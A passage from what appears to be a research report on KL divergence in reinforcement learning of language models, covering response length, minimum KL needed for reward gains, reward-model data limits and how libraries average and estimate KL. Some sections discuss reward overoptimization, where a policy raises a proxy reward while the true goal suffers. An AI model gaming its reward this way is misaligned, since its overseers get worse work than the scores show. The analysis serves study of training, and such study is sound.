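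Looping mostly disappeared at the higher sampling temperatures that developers usually use in training, so loops may be rare in training samples. But the one-in-a-million responses in the second example are rare too, and could well be mostly loops. Pipis and colleagues note that a model becomes more confident in a repetition the longer it goes on, so continuing a loop adds almost no KL.

Training can produce this kind of length. In the distillation runs, the student's probability for its usual end-of-sequence token fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero, and many responses ran to the limit of 7,168 tokens. These responses often gave the correct answer early and continued with redundant text. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with reinforcement learning, and the long responses of one, Mistral-7B-v0.1, were incoherent text in several languages.

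Even coherent long responses may be the wrong ones to favour. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, sampled from their reasoning model s1-32B until each response was below a length limit. This changes how often each length appears, but not the distribution of responses at a given length. The strictest limit took an average of 655 attempts per response, so the average KL was at most log 655, or 6.5 nats. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell as they relaxed the limit. They suspect that the longer responses were often those in which the model had made a mistake and was backtracking. If so, reweighting towards longer responses would favour attempts that had gone wrong.

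Muennighoff and colleagues also forced the model to keep reasoning by blocking the token that ends its reasoning and, in most versions, adding a word such as "Wait". Blocking the token twice without adding a word left AIME accuracy at 50% and lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 93.0% to 90.2%. With "Wait", AIME accuracy rose to 53.3% and MATH-500 accuracy stayed at 93.0%. The gain on AIME 2024 is only one question out of 30, but the loss on MATH-500 without an added word is 14 questions out of 500.

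Replacing the end token with "Wait" adds more KL than blocking the end token and rescaling the other probabilities. If the end token has a probability of 0.99 and "Wait" has 0.001, blocking adds 4.6 nats and replacing adds 6.9. In this experiment, adding "Wait" worked better despite the higher KL.

Adding more continuations soon stopped helping. Muennighoff and colleagues reached 57% on AIME by using "Wait" more times, but accuracy levelled off at six continuations, and blocking the end token too often could put the model into a loop. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) found that similar forcing gave lower accuracy than ordinary sampling in almost every case for models trained on R1's outputs. When Zavidnyi and colleagues applied up to four continuations to their 4,000-token model, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens, but its AIME accuracy under a 64,000-token limit did not change. At 4.6 nats each,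 four continuations would add 18 nats of KL, while the ceiling would rise by about 540. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a special token that had a trained internal representation. This token improved on "Wait" where "Wait" already helped, and made no significant difference elsewhere.

Successful reinforcement learning often changes what a model does in its responses as well as how long they are. Zeng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 training iterations, which would cost 1.6 nats if the probability of stopping didn't vary with position in the response. Over training, the share of its responses that checked a result or worked through cases rose three- to fourfold. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking went from almost none of the responses to about half.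 *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" also rose suddenly during training. But Qwen2.5-7B and 32B already showed these behaviors before training, and their responses got longer with little change in how often the behaviors appeared.

Making long responses useful as well as long adds to the KL, but the increase could be modest. If one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses over 5,000 tokens contained the right kind of reasoning, selecting only those would add log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the 13.8 nats in the second example. Training is unlikely to select so precisely and will probably change many other things too.

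### When the reference policy can predict the rest

A policy can change the content of its output without adding KL at every token. In forced continuation, the software inserts "Wait" and the model continues from there. If the model samples from its usual distribution, the KL at every later token is zero until the next intervention, even though the text is completely different from what it would have been. A trained policy could similarly keep KL low on later tokens by learning to start a check at the right moment, provided that the reference policy would carry out the check in much the same way once it had begun.

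Some evidence supports this. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared base and trained models on the same text and found that token KL was highest at the first two positions. Giving the base model an effective opening brought its accuracy close to the trained model's, which suggests that the base model could already do most of what followed. Yang studied models that already reasoned at length before reinforcement learning and looked for new steps in their solutions after training. In a random sample, nine out of ten of the steps that a human reader confirmed also appeared in the original model's samples. If the reference policy takes a step in one sample out of eight, taking it every time adds at most log 8, or 2.1 nats, of KL.

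Even so, if KL averages only 0.001 nats per token over the later text, 20,000 tokens add 20 nats. That is three times the minimum KL needed to go from 500 tokens to 5,000 with a constant stopping probability.

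## How much KL a higher reward requires

With a pass/fail reward, the minimum KL needed to reach a 100% pass rate is log(1/p), where p is the base pass rate, the probability that the reference policy passes in one attempt. That is 2.3 nats for a question the reference policy solves one time in ten, and 9.2 nats for one it solves one time in ten thousand. This minimum does not depend on the number of tokens in the solution. Training usually ends with a larger KL than the reward requires.

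### The closest policy that always passes

Let b be the base pass rate on a prompt, and let q* be the reference policy q conditioned on passing. This distribution gives each passing response y probability q(y)/b and each failing response probability zero. If we draw responses from q until one passes, the passing response is a sample from q*.

Now take any policy p that always passes. For every response it gives, q(y) = b · q*(y), so

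log( p(y)/q(y) ) = log( p(y)/q*(y) ) + log(1/b).

Averaging over the responses of p gives

KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖q*) + log(1/b).

The term KL(p‖q*) is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q* are the same. So every policy that always passes has a KL of at least log(1/b), and only the conditioned reference policy reaches this minimum.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the same result and extends it to lower targets. The minimum KL for a pass rate of a is

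a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The policy that reaches a higher pass rate with the least KL multiplies the probability of every passing response by one factor and the probability of every failing response by a smaller one.

| Base pass rate | Minimum KL to pass 90% of the time | Minimum KL to pass always |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 3.82 | 4.61 |
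| 1 in 10,000 | 7.96 | 9.21 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.1 | 13.8 |

Best-of-n sampling also reaches the minimum KL for its pass rate if it chooses at random among the passing samples. With a base pass rate of 10% and n = 22, it passes 90% of the time at a KL of 1.76 nats. The usual best-of-n formula overestimates this KL at 2.14 nats because it is accurate only when ties are rare, and nearly all samples tie under a pass-or-fail reward.

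The conditioned policy may write longer responses than the reference policy, but log(1/b) already includes the KL from that change in length. Suppose 90% of the reference policy's responses are short, and 5% of those pass, while the other 10% are long, and 55% of those pass. The overall pass rate b is then 10%, so log(1/b) is 2.30 nats. Conditioned on passing, 55% of responses are long. The shift in length accounts for 0.63 nats, and the change in content accounts for the rest.

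The minimum KL for a set of questions is the average of the minimums for each question. If the reference policy solves one question half the time and another once in ten thousand attempts, always solving both requires an average of at least 4.95 nats. Applying the formula to the average pass rate of 25% would give only 1.39 nats. Because the formula is convex, using average pass rates never overestimates the minimum. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 therefore required an average of at least 0.96 nats per question, and possibly several times that if the gains came on questions the base model rarely solved. Even that is far below the ceiling for a typical response, which is in the thousands of nats.

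### Answers and wording

Many responses can reach the same answer by different routes. The chain rule can group responses by answer, just as it can group them by length:

KL(p‖q) equals the KL between the distributions of answers under p and q, plus the average, over answers drawn from p, of the KL between their distributions of responses with that answer.

The first term measures changes in what the policy answers, and the second, the wording term, measures changes in how it reaches an answer. Mu and colleagues show that the wording term can be zero without loss if every output in a group earns the same reward and has the same consequences.

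For a question with one correct answer, the answer term of an always-correct policy is exactly log(1/b), where b is the base pass rate, and the rest of the policy's KL comes from wording. Suppose that b is 10% and that the policy collapses onto one ordinary correct solution of 10,000 tokens. At 0.207 nats per token, the average for the R1-trained Llama models, its KL is about 2,070 nats, of which the answer term is 2.3.

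The wording and answer terms do not correspond to the KL of the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens. Suppose the reference policy picks a sound method 10% of the time and reaches the right answer exactly when it does. A policy that always picks the sound method has all 2.3 nats of its KL at the token where it chooses the method. By the time it writes the answer, both policies assign the same probabilities to the next tokens. The split by answer still assigns all 2.3 nats to the answer term, because the choice of method raised the probability of the right answer from 10% to 100%.

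Answers can also become less varied during training while wording becomes more varied. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reports that the ProRL model's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66 and its average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52. DAPO-32B showed the same pattern, but both entropies fell for the AceReason and Skywork models. Entropies aren't KL divergences, so these figures don't give the size of either term, but they suggest that a policy can become much more consistent in its answers while still varying how it writes them.

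Reward-neutral KL, which Gao and colleagues warned about, comes from changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. If the proxy reward depends only on the answer, the wording term does not increase it. The wording term is then reward-neutral if people only want the right number. If they also want reasoning that they can read and check, a change in wording can lower the gold reward while the proxy reward stays the same.

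If the reward depends on more than the answer, the responses have to be divided into finer groups. A reward model that scores a whole essay may give every essay a different score, which would put each response in its own group.

### Rewards on a continuous scale

With a graded reward, the policy that gains the most for a given KL multiplies each response's probability by exp(λ · reward) and rescales, where a larger λ means a larger KL. Suppose that rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This reweighting then raises the average reward by λσ² at a KL of λ²σ²/2, so the largest gain from K nats is

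σ · √(2K).

A gain of two standard deviations requires at least 2 nats of KL, and a gain of four requires at least 8. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, just under the limit of 3.44 for its KL of 5.9 nats. The limit grows with the square root of KL, which helps explain why gold reward plotted against the square root of KL starts out close to a straight line.

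Length does not appear here because σ describes the reward of a whole response. It matters if the reward adds up token by token. In the independent-token setting of *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang et al.), the best policy then has the same KL at every position, so doubling the number of tokens doubles the KL needed for a fixed gain per token. A reward for each polite word in a response would behave roughly like this, but a reward that checks one final answer would not.

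### How much KL preference data can support

Training data limits how accurate a learned reward model can be, and therefore how much KL is useful when optimizing against it. Gao and colleagues found that training the reward model on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but they found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance.

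Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such a formula from a very simple model. It has a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each response relevant with probability s, which Aouad and colleagues write as p and which has nothing to do with the pass rate. The training data consist of M comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better. Whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt that will come up later. The reference policy chooses among relevant responses without any knowledge of their rewards, and the trained policy can use the comparisons but must stay within an average KL of K nats. Its gain in gold reward is then at most

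σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2sM) } ).

The K part is the same limit as for graded rewards, and it would apply even to a policy that knew every gold reward. The M part comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which an average of 2sM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2sM. The M part contains a logarithm because the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only as σ√(2 log N).

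KL beyond log(1 + 2sM) nats cannot raise the bound. For M = 300,000 comparisons, all relevant to every prompt (s = 1), this limit is log 600,001, or 13.3 nats. If only 1% of responses are relevant (s = 0.01), the limit is 8.7 nats. Ten times as much data raises the limit by only 2.3 nats, and doubling it from 13.3 nats would take about 180 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get fairly close to the bound. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, and so to rank them all. For M = 300,000, that is 775 responses, and picking the best of them corresponds to log 775, or 6.7 nats. Under this model, the useful budget at s = 1 is therefore between 6.7 and 13.3 nats if the pairs are well chosen. Noisy labels weaken the lower bound but leave the upper bound unchanged.

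The bound alone implies a plateau but not a decline. For their guarantee, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the data. With that proxy, expected gold reward always equals expected proxy reward, so overoptimization in the strict sense cannot occur. Gold reward falls only when the proxy is worse than the data allow, as a trained neural network generally is.

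Their experiment resembles the one from 2022, with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the reference policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The largest dataset had 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers used fewer prompts to make smaller datasets, the smallest with 600 pairs. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with every proxy, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached at any n.

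This peak rose with the amount of data about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a straight line in √(log M) had an R² (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The larger proxies gave 0.989 and 0.972. With sampled noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963. Reweighting the sampled responses by exp(λ · reward), instead of picking the best one, gave much the same results.

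The experiment is better evidence for slow growth than for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fitted almost as well as the square root with clean labels (0.990) and very slightly better with noisy ones. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the square root fitted better by a statistically significant margin.

It also doesn't test the 13.3 nats, because best-of-8,192 has a KL of only 8.0 nats. If s were 1, the upper bound would stop depending on M above roughly 1,500 comparisons, but the measured peak kept rising up to 300,000. Either each prompt benefits from far fewer comparisons than the total, or the bound is loose. Aouad and colleagues do not estimate s, and doing so seems hard. The evaluation prompts and responses were all new, so the proxies must have learned features that carry over between responses. In the theory, responses have independent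 rewards and nothing carries over except through s.

Responses in the experiment had at most 1,024 tokens, and both methods selected from the reference policy's own samples, so differences in wording could add little KL. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training for future work. However, the theory treats each response as a single item and would give the same 13.3 nats for responses of 20,000 tokens. If a reinforcement learning run against a reward model trained on that many comparisons reached 200 nats, the theory would imply that at least 186 of those nats did not raise the limit on gold reward.

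### Why training ends above the minimum

Gradient training will not necessarily find the always-passing policy closest to the reference policy. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that once a policy gives only correct responses, the gradient of a pass-or-fail reward is zero, however the policy divides its probability among them. A policy that recites one memorized solution gets the same reward as the reference policy conditioned on passing.

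Training on a policy's own samples makes passing responses more likely in proportion to how often the policy already gives them, which pulls the policy towards its own distribution conditioned on passing. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves that policy gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-passing policy closest to its starting point, among those that the model can represent. The proof requires the set of representable policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. Neural networks of a fixed size probably don't satisfy this, because a third network usually can't exactly reproduce a mixture of two networks' distributions over whole responses.

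Dymetman gives a toy example in which a restricted policy needs more KL than the minimum. Responses have three tokens, each with three possible values, and a response passes if its last token matches its first. The trained policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one. Suppose for simplicity that the reference policy gives all 27 responses equally often. Nine of them pass, so the minimum KL for always passing is log 3, or 1.1 nats. The restricted policy can always pass only if each middle token it uses always follows the same first token, which leaves it with at most three different responses. Its minimum KL is therefore log 9, or 2.2 nats. If it collapses onto one response, its KL is log 27, or 3.3 nats.

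Dymetman expects a milder version of the same problem in real language models, even though they can look back at the whole response. A network can easily memorize one passing response, but matching the reference policy's proportions over all passing responses is hard. When the KL penalty is weak, any gain in pass rate outweighs staying close to the reference policy, so training tends to collapse the policy onto a few responses. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, likewise argue that reinforcement learning concentrates on a narrow part of the conditioned policy. They train models to approximate that policy directly, using formal proofs that a program can check, and report that this can preserve more variety in a model's proofs.

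Narrowing the policy to fewer passing responses adds little KL unless the narrowing is extreme. If the policy keeps only responses that hold a thousandth of the reference policy's probability of passing, the KL rises by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. To go from 2.3 nats to 200 by narrowing alone, it would have to keep about one part in 10⁸⁶ of that probability. Small differences at thousands of tokens reach 200 nats much more easily. Many of those differences may not affect the reward, because *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) finds that the gain in accuracy is concentrated at the few positions where the trained and reference models' most likely tokens differ.

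Changes that are simple for a network to learn can also require more KL than the minimum. One example is always using an effective opening, like those in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. Suppose a model passes 10% of the time overall and 60% of the time after a certain opening, which it uses once in a thousand responses. Always using that opening requires 6.9 nats of KL, about nine times the minimum of 0.75 for a 60% pass rate, but this is still small for a long response.

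### Questions that the reference policy almost never solves

The logarithm keeps the minimum KL modest even for very low pass rates, but those rates may be low because the solution is long. If a solution requires 20 independent decisions and the reference policy gets each one right 10% of the time, the base pass rate is 10⁻²⁰ and the minimum KL is 46 nats. With 200 such decisions, the minimum is 460 nats. Longer solutions can therefore require more KL, but the minimum depends on the number of hard decisions, not the number of tokens. Adding routine algebra between the decisions would not change the minimum if the reference policy does the algebra reliably.

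A model cannot learn much directly from questions it almost never solves. With 16 samples per question, as in R1-Zero's training, a question with a base pass rate of one in ten thousand produces a passing sample only 0.16% of the time. When all 16 samples fail, they score the same and the question contributes nothing to the update. The model could still learn to solve it by first improving on easier questions. Solving it might then require a much larger KL from the original reference policy than one could have found by sampling from that policy.

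This minimum would also be hard to measure. If 1,000 samples from the reference policy all fail, the base pass rate is probably below 0.3%, so the minimum is probably above 5.8 nats, but the samples don't give an upper bound. Kruszewski and colleagues similarly note that, in formal proofs, harder theorems may have only rare derivations.

### When the network needs the extra tokens

KL measures how unlikely a response was under the reference policy, not how much computation it takes to produce. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the reference policy guessed uniformly when it had to answer immediately, a policy that always gave the right answer immediately would have a KL of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. No real network could do this for every question, because it would have to solve competition problems without any working. A network of a given size may need long reasoning to answer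 correctly and reliably.

This objection is harder to answer than the others because the proof that log(1/b) is the minimum covers all possible distributions, including ones that no network can represent. Dymetman cites earlier proofs that for some language models and some simple checks, no model of the same kind can match the conditioned policy exactly. The minimum over policies that a network can represent may therefore be higher than log(1/b) and could depend on length.

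How much higher the KL must be depends mostly on whether the reference policy sometimes reasons its way to the answer. For example, it might pass 10% of the time, with only 1% of its passing responses containing working that a network could reproduce reliably. Always giving that kind of response would take log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, instead of the 2.3 nats needed to always pass. This amount is the same however long the working is, because it depends only on the probability of such a response. But a real network will not match the reference policy's wording perfectly while it reasons, and each mismatch adds some KL. This extra KL grows with the number of tokens, and nobody seems to have measured how much of it a reasoning model could avoid.

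## KL per response and KL per token

Researchers measure a run's KL divergence by sampling a batch of responses from the trained policy and averaging over either responses or tokens. With long outputs, the two averages differ by a factor of thousands, and either may appear on a plot labelled simply "KL".

### Three ways to average

Take a batch of N responses, where response i has Tᵢ tokens and dᵢₜ is the token KL at its position t. There are three common summaries:

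- Sequence KL: (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ dᵢₜ. Add up the token KLs in each response, then average over responses.
- Response-averaged token KL: (1/N) · Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) · Σₜ dᵢₜ. Take the mean within each response, then average those means over responses.
- Pooled token KL: Σᵢ Σₜ dᵢₜ / Σᵢ Tᵢ. Add up the token KLs in the whole batch, then divide by the number of tokens in the batch.

By the chain rule, only the sequence KL estimates the divergence between the two policies' distributions over responses. The other two are versions of mean token KL, measured in nats per token.

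Suppose the batch has one response of 100 tokens with a token KL of 0.05 nats throughout, and one of 10,000 tokens with a token KL of 0.001 nats throughout. Their totals are 5 and 10 nats, so the sequence KL is the mean, 7.5 nats. The response-averaged token KL is the mean of 0.05 and 0.001, or 0.0255. The pooled token KL is 15/10,100, or about 0.0015.

The pooled figure equals the sequence KL divided by the average length (7.5/5,050), so anyone who knows the average length can convert between them. This doesn't work for the response-averaged figure. If the 100-token response had a token KL of 0.001 and the 10,000-token response had 0.05, the response-averaged figure and the average length would still be 0.0255 and 5,050 tokens, but the sequence KL would rise from 7.5 to 250 nats.

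Lengthening only the long response also affects the three figures differently. The table shows the effect of adding 10,000 tokens.

| Token KL of the added tokens | Sequence KL | Response-averaged | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing added) | 7.5 | 0.02550 | 0.00149 |
| 0 | 7.5 | 0.02525 | 0.00075 |
| 0.0005 | 10.0 | 0.02538 | 0.00100 |
| 0.001 | 12.5 | 0.02550 | 0.00124 |
| 0.002 | 17.5 | 0.02575 | 0.00174 |

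If the added tokens average 0.0005 nats each, total KL rises by a third while both per-token means fall. The pooled mean falls whenever the added tokens average less than the batch's current mean of 0.00149, but the response-averaged mean falls only when they average less than the long response's own mean of 0.001. Between those two values, the pooled mean falls and the response-averaged mean rises.

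Mean token KL is useful for local questions, such as how differently two policies continue the same text or whether the change is concentrated early or late in a response, but a plot of token KL against position is better for these than a single mean. Suppose training adds 3 nats of KL at each of the first two tokens and changes nothing afterwards. The sequence KL is 6 nats at any response length, but the mean is 0.012 nats per token for a 500-token response and 0.0003 for a 20,000-token one.

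Response averaging suits comparisons across prompts of different difficulty because it gives every response the same weight. Pooling weights every token equally, so the longest responses dominate the mean. At the average lengths that Jiang and colleagues measured, about 93% of the tokens in an even mixture of grade-school arithmetic and AIME 2025 questions would come from AIME. A large change in KL on the arithmetic questions would therefore barely affect the pooled mean.

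### How much can behaviour change at a given KL?

Sequence KL limits how much expected reward can differ between two policies. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a version of this limit for models that learn one task after another, because they want to know how much an old task can suffer when a model trains on a new one. If rewards span a range of B, responses have at most H tokens, and d̄ is the sequence KL divided by H, then

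|difference in expected reward| ≤ B · √( H · d̄ / 2 ).

The proof first bounds the difference in expected reward by B times the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality then bounds total variation by √(KL/2), and the chain rule replaces the sequence KL with H · d̄. Luo and colleagues put the old policy first in the KL and average over its responses, but the result holds in either order because total variation is symmetric.

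At a fixed mean token KL, the bound therefore grows with the square root of length, so quadrupling the length doubles the bound. Once H · d̄ reaches 2 nats, the bound equals B, the full range of the reward, and no longer restricts how far expected rewards can differ. This happens at 2,000 tokens when d̄ is 0.001 nats per token, and at 200 tokens when it is 0.01. For the bound to be useful at 20,000 tokens, d̄ must be below 0.0001.

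A tighter inequality wouldn't help much. A policy can go from passing 10% of the time to always passing with a KL of 2.3 nats, and a KL of 200 nats can accompany the same improvement or no change in reward at all.

A similar bound applies to diversity, but it becomes uninformative at half the length. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, study the probability that two independent responses to one prompt match. This probability can differ between a target distribution and a model by at most √(L · d̄), where L is the average response length, including the end token, and d̄ is the pooled token KL. Two independent responses have twice the KL of one, so the bound reaches 1, the largest possible difference, when the sequence KL reaches 1 nat. At 0.001 nats per token, this happens at an average length of 1,000 tokens.

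Even for very short answers, the bound is loose. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on three opinion surveys with single-choice answers. With all the training data, the median KL from the human answers to the model's was between 0.012 and 0.045 nats, depending on the survey and model. At those values the bound allows a gap of 0.11 to 0.21 in the probability of a match, but the median gaps they measured were 0.018 to 0.031. They also trained the models to write programs, which can be hundreds of tokens long. They did not estimate the sequence KL for that task, and they acknowledge that the bound is uninformative about those results.

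Guarantees about the training procedure can loosen much faster with length. Training software usually generates responses with one copy of the model and updates another, and the two copies can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The software then uses the first copy's responses to estimate whether an update will improve the second. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the classical bound on the error in this estimate grows with the square of length. With 4,096 tokens and a token KL of at most 0.0001 nats after any prefix, the bound is 1,677, for a reward that cannot exceed 1. The paper's own bounds reduce this to 35, or to 8.2 if the sequence KL is only 0.01 nats, but both are still too large to guarantee anything.

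In the same example, the sequence KL is at most 0.41 nats, so by the reward bound the two copies' expected rewards differ by at most 0.45. This shows that the policies are close, but the available theory can't guarantee that the update is an improvement.

Li and colleagues also prove that a small sequence KL doesn't limit the largest token KL. If two policies differ by 1 nat after one prefix that occurs once in a thousand responses, and agree everywhere else, the sequence KL is 0.001 nats but the largest token KL is 1 nat. All three averages can hide such a difference, so the largest token KLs are also worth reporting when rare but serious changes in behaviour matter.

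The names that papers give these quantities can mislead. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a bound using an "average token-level" divergence, which sums the total variation over all tokens in a response and then averages over responses, without dividing by length. Using a true per-token mean in the bound would make its penalty term 10,000 times too small for 10,000-token responses. Luo and colleagues divide by the maximum length instead of the actual length. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, their mean for the two-response example would be 7.5/20,000, or about 0.0004, which is about a quarter of the pooled figure.

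### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

The definitions above assume that the token KLs are known. Computing one exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary under both policies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a response of 10,000 tokens requires a billion probabilities from each model. An estimate that uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens requires 10,000 from each.

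Two estimates of this kind are common. Let r be the reference policy's probability for the sampled token divided by the trained policy's. Then

- k1 = −log r
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL. k3 adds the term r − 1, which averages to zero over the trained policy's samples and partly cancels the noise in k1. Unlike k1, it is never negative. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of KL regularization, writes both as sums over the tokens of a response and shows that both are unbiased for the sequence KL.

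k1 can be much noisier than k3. Suppose the reference policy assigns 50% probability to each of two tokens, and the trained policy assigns them 55% and 45%. The token KL is 0.0050 nats. k1 is either 0.095 or −0.105, with a standard deviation of 0.10, twenty times the KL it estimates. k3 is either 0.0044 or 0.0058, with a standard deviation of 0.0007.

This advantage depends on the policies being close. With the 90/10 split from the start of the report, the standard deviations are 0.66 for k1 and 0.67 for k3.

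Tang and Munos compared these estimates in a small simulation and included k2, which is half the square of the log-ratio. k2 and k3 had smaller errors than k1 with few samples, but k2 had the largest error with many samples because more data doesn't remove its bias. In the 90/10 example, k2 averages 0.285 nats, while the true value is 0.368.

The noise in k1 accumulates over a long response. At each position, the gap between the sampled log-ratio and the token KL has mean zero given the preceding tokens, so gaps at different positions are uncorrelated and their variances add. When the policies are close, the variance of one log-ratio is about twice the token KL. The k1 total for a single response therefore has a variance of about 2K and a standard deviation of about √(2K), where K is the sequence KL in nats. Variation in length and token KL across responses usually increases this spread.

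If every token in a response had the 55/45 split, 100 tokens would give a sequence KL of 0.5 nats and a k1 total with a standard deviation of 1. Almost a third of responses would have a negative total. At 10,000 tokens, the sequence KL would be 50 nats and the standard deviation 10, so the standard deviation would fall from twice the KL to a fifth of it. Averaging over 64 of these longer responses would give a standard error of about 1.25 nats, which is good enough for most plots.

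Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) argue in *To Reason or to Fabricate* against using KL directly as a training objective for long reasoning, because the growing variance can overwhelm the training signal. This is a reasonable worry about gradients, but the variance is less of a problem for measurement, where researchers can average over many responses and the relative error shrinks with length.

### What k3 can miss

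k3 is reliable only if r − 1 really does average to zero in the samples at hand. It may not do so when the trained policy has almost stopped using a token that the reference policy favours.

This happens in the earlier example, where the trained policy always continues at points where the reference policy would stop with probability 0.99. If the trained policy keeps the other tokens in their original proportions, every sampled token has r = 0.01. k1 then gives the correct 4.6 nats, but k3 gives 0.01 − 1 + 4.6, or about 3.6 nats. If the trained policy instead stops once in a million times, k3 is unbiased in principle, but the missing 0.99 nats come entirely from those rare stops, where k3 is about 990,000. A batch of ordinary size will almost certainly not contain one. Over nine such continuations, k3 would nearly always give about 33 nats instead of 41.

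More generally, k3 underestimates the KL by the probability that the reference policy gives to tokens missing from the trained policy's samples. This error is at most 1 nat per token, and usually far less. But if that probability averages 0.1%, the error adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens. Training that makes a policy more predictable, or top-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens, could easily have this effect.

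k3 can also hide problems that k1 reveals. A negative k1 estimate is a sign that the sample is too small or that the responses came from the wrong policy. If the responses were mistakenly sampled from the reference policy, k1 would average below zero, but k3 would still be positive. Both estimates use the same two probabilities, so logging both takes almost no extra compute, and a persistent gap between them is a reason to look at individual tokens.

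The measured KL also depends on the software that computes the probabilities. Qi and colleagues ran the same model with identical parameters in a generation engine and a training engine, and found that the ratio between the two engines' probabilities was very unstable for unlikely tokens. Li and colleagues give an extreme example from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. A small numerical difference can send a token through a different part of the network and change its probability from 0.9 to 0.001. If one engine computes the trained policy's probabilities and the other computes the reference policy's, these discrepancies enter the KL at every token, even before training begins.

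### What the training libraries log

Many reported KL curves come from open-source libraries for reinforcement learning on language models, such as TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. *A Comedy of Estimators* cites all three when it warns that incorrect gradient estimators have spread through public libraries, and Tang and Munos point to TRL and Open Instruct. Both criticisms are about how the software differentiates a KL penalty during training, which is separate from how it averages the KL in its logs. Either can be wrong when the other is right, and a metric called "kl" could be any of the three averages.

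The two-response example can be used to test which average a logging function computes. Given one response of 100 tokens at 0.05 nats per token and one of 10,000 tokens at 0.001, the function should return 7.5 if it averages the total KL of each response, 0.0255 if it averages the per-token means of the responses, or 0.0015 if it averages over all tokens. The result holds only for the version tested, because code changes between releases.

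Readers can sometimes tell whether a published KL curve is per response or per token without seeing the code. R1-Zero's gain on AIME 2024 required a sequence KL of at least 0.96 nats per question. If another run made the same gain and reported a KL of 0.05 nats from its original model on those questions, that figure would almost certainly be per token.

### An earlier version of the dispute

Researchers had already debated whether to sum or average over tokens in preference training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It scores each response by the log-ratio between the trained and reference policies, summed over tokens and multiplied by a constant. Training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

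Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that summing KL over each response's tokens exaggerates the gap between the chosen and rejected responses when the chosen one is longer and understates it when the chosen one is shorter, which teaches the model to be verbose. They decided against dividing each sum by the response's length because averaging smooths away the variation between tokens. Their method, SamPO, instead samples the same number of tokens from both responses.

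Suppose the chosen response has 10,000 tokens, each with a log-ratio of 0.001, and the rejected one has 100 tokens, each with a log-ratio of 0.05. DPO's sums are 10 and 5, so the model appears to favour the chosen response by 5. If SamPO normalizes for length by sampling 100 tokens from each, the totals are 0.1 and 5, and the model appears to favour the rejected response by 4.9.

Lu and colleagues tested SamPO on models of 2.8, 8 and 13 billion parameters and report improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO. The 2024 results cover summaries, dialogue and standard benchmarks, so they may not carry over to long reasoning. They also don't show that a mean is the better way to report KL, because people can choose a training score by which version trains the better model. Lu and colleagues describe the summed log-ratio of a response as a KL divergence, but the responses come from a fixed dataset, so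 the sum is not an average over the trained policy's own outputs and can be negative.

### What to report

For another researcher to compare a KL figure with their own, a paper should give:

- the reference policy, including whether it changed during training
- the order of the two policies in the KL, and which policy generated the responses
- the formula for the average, including what it divides by
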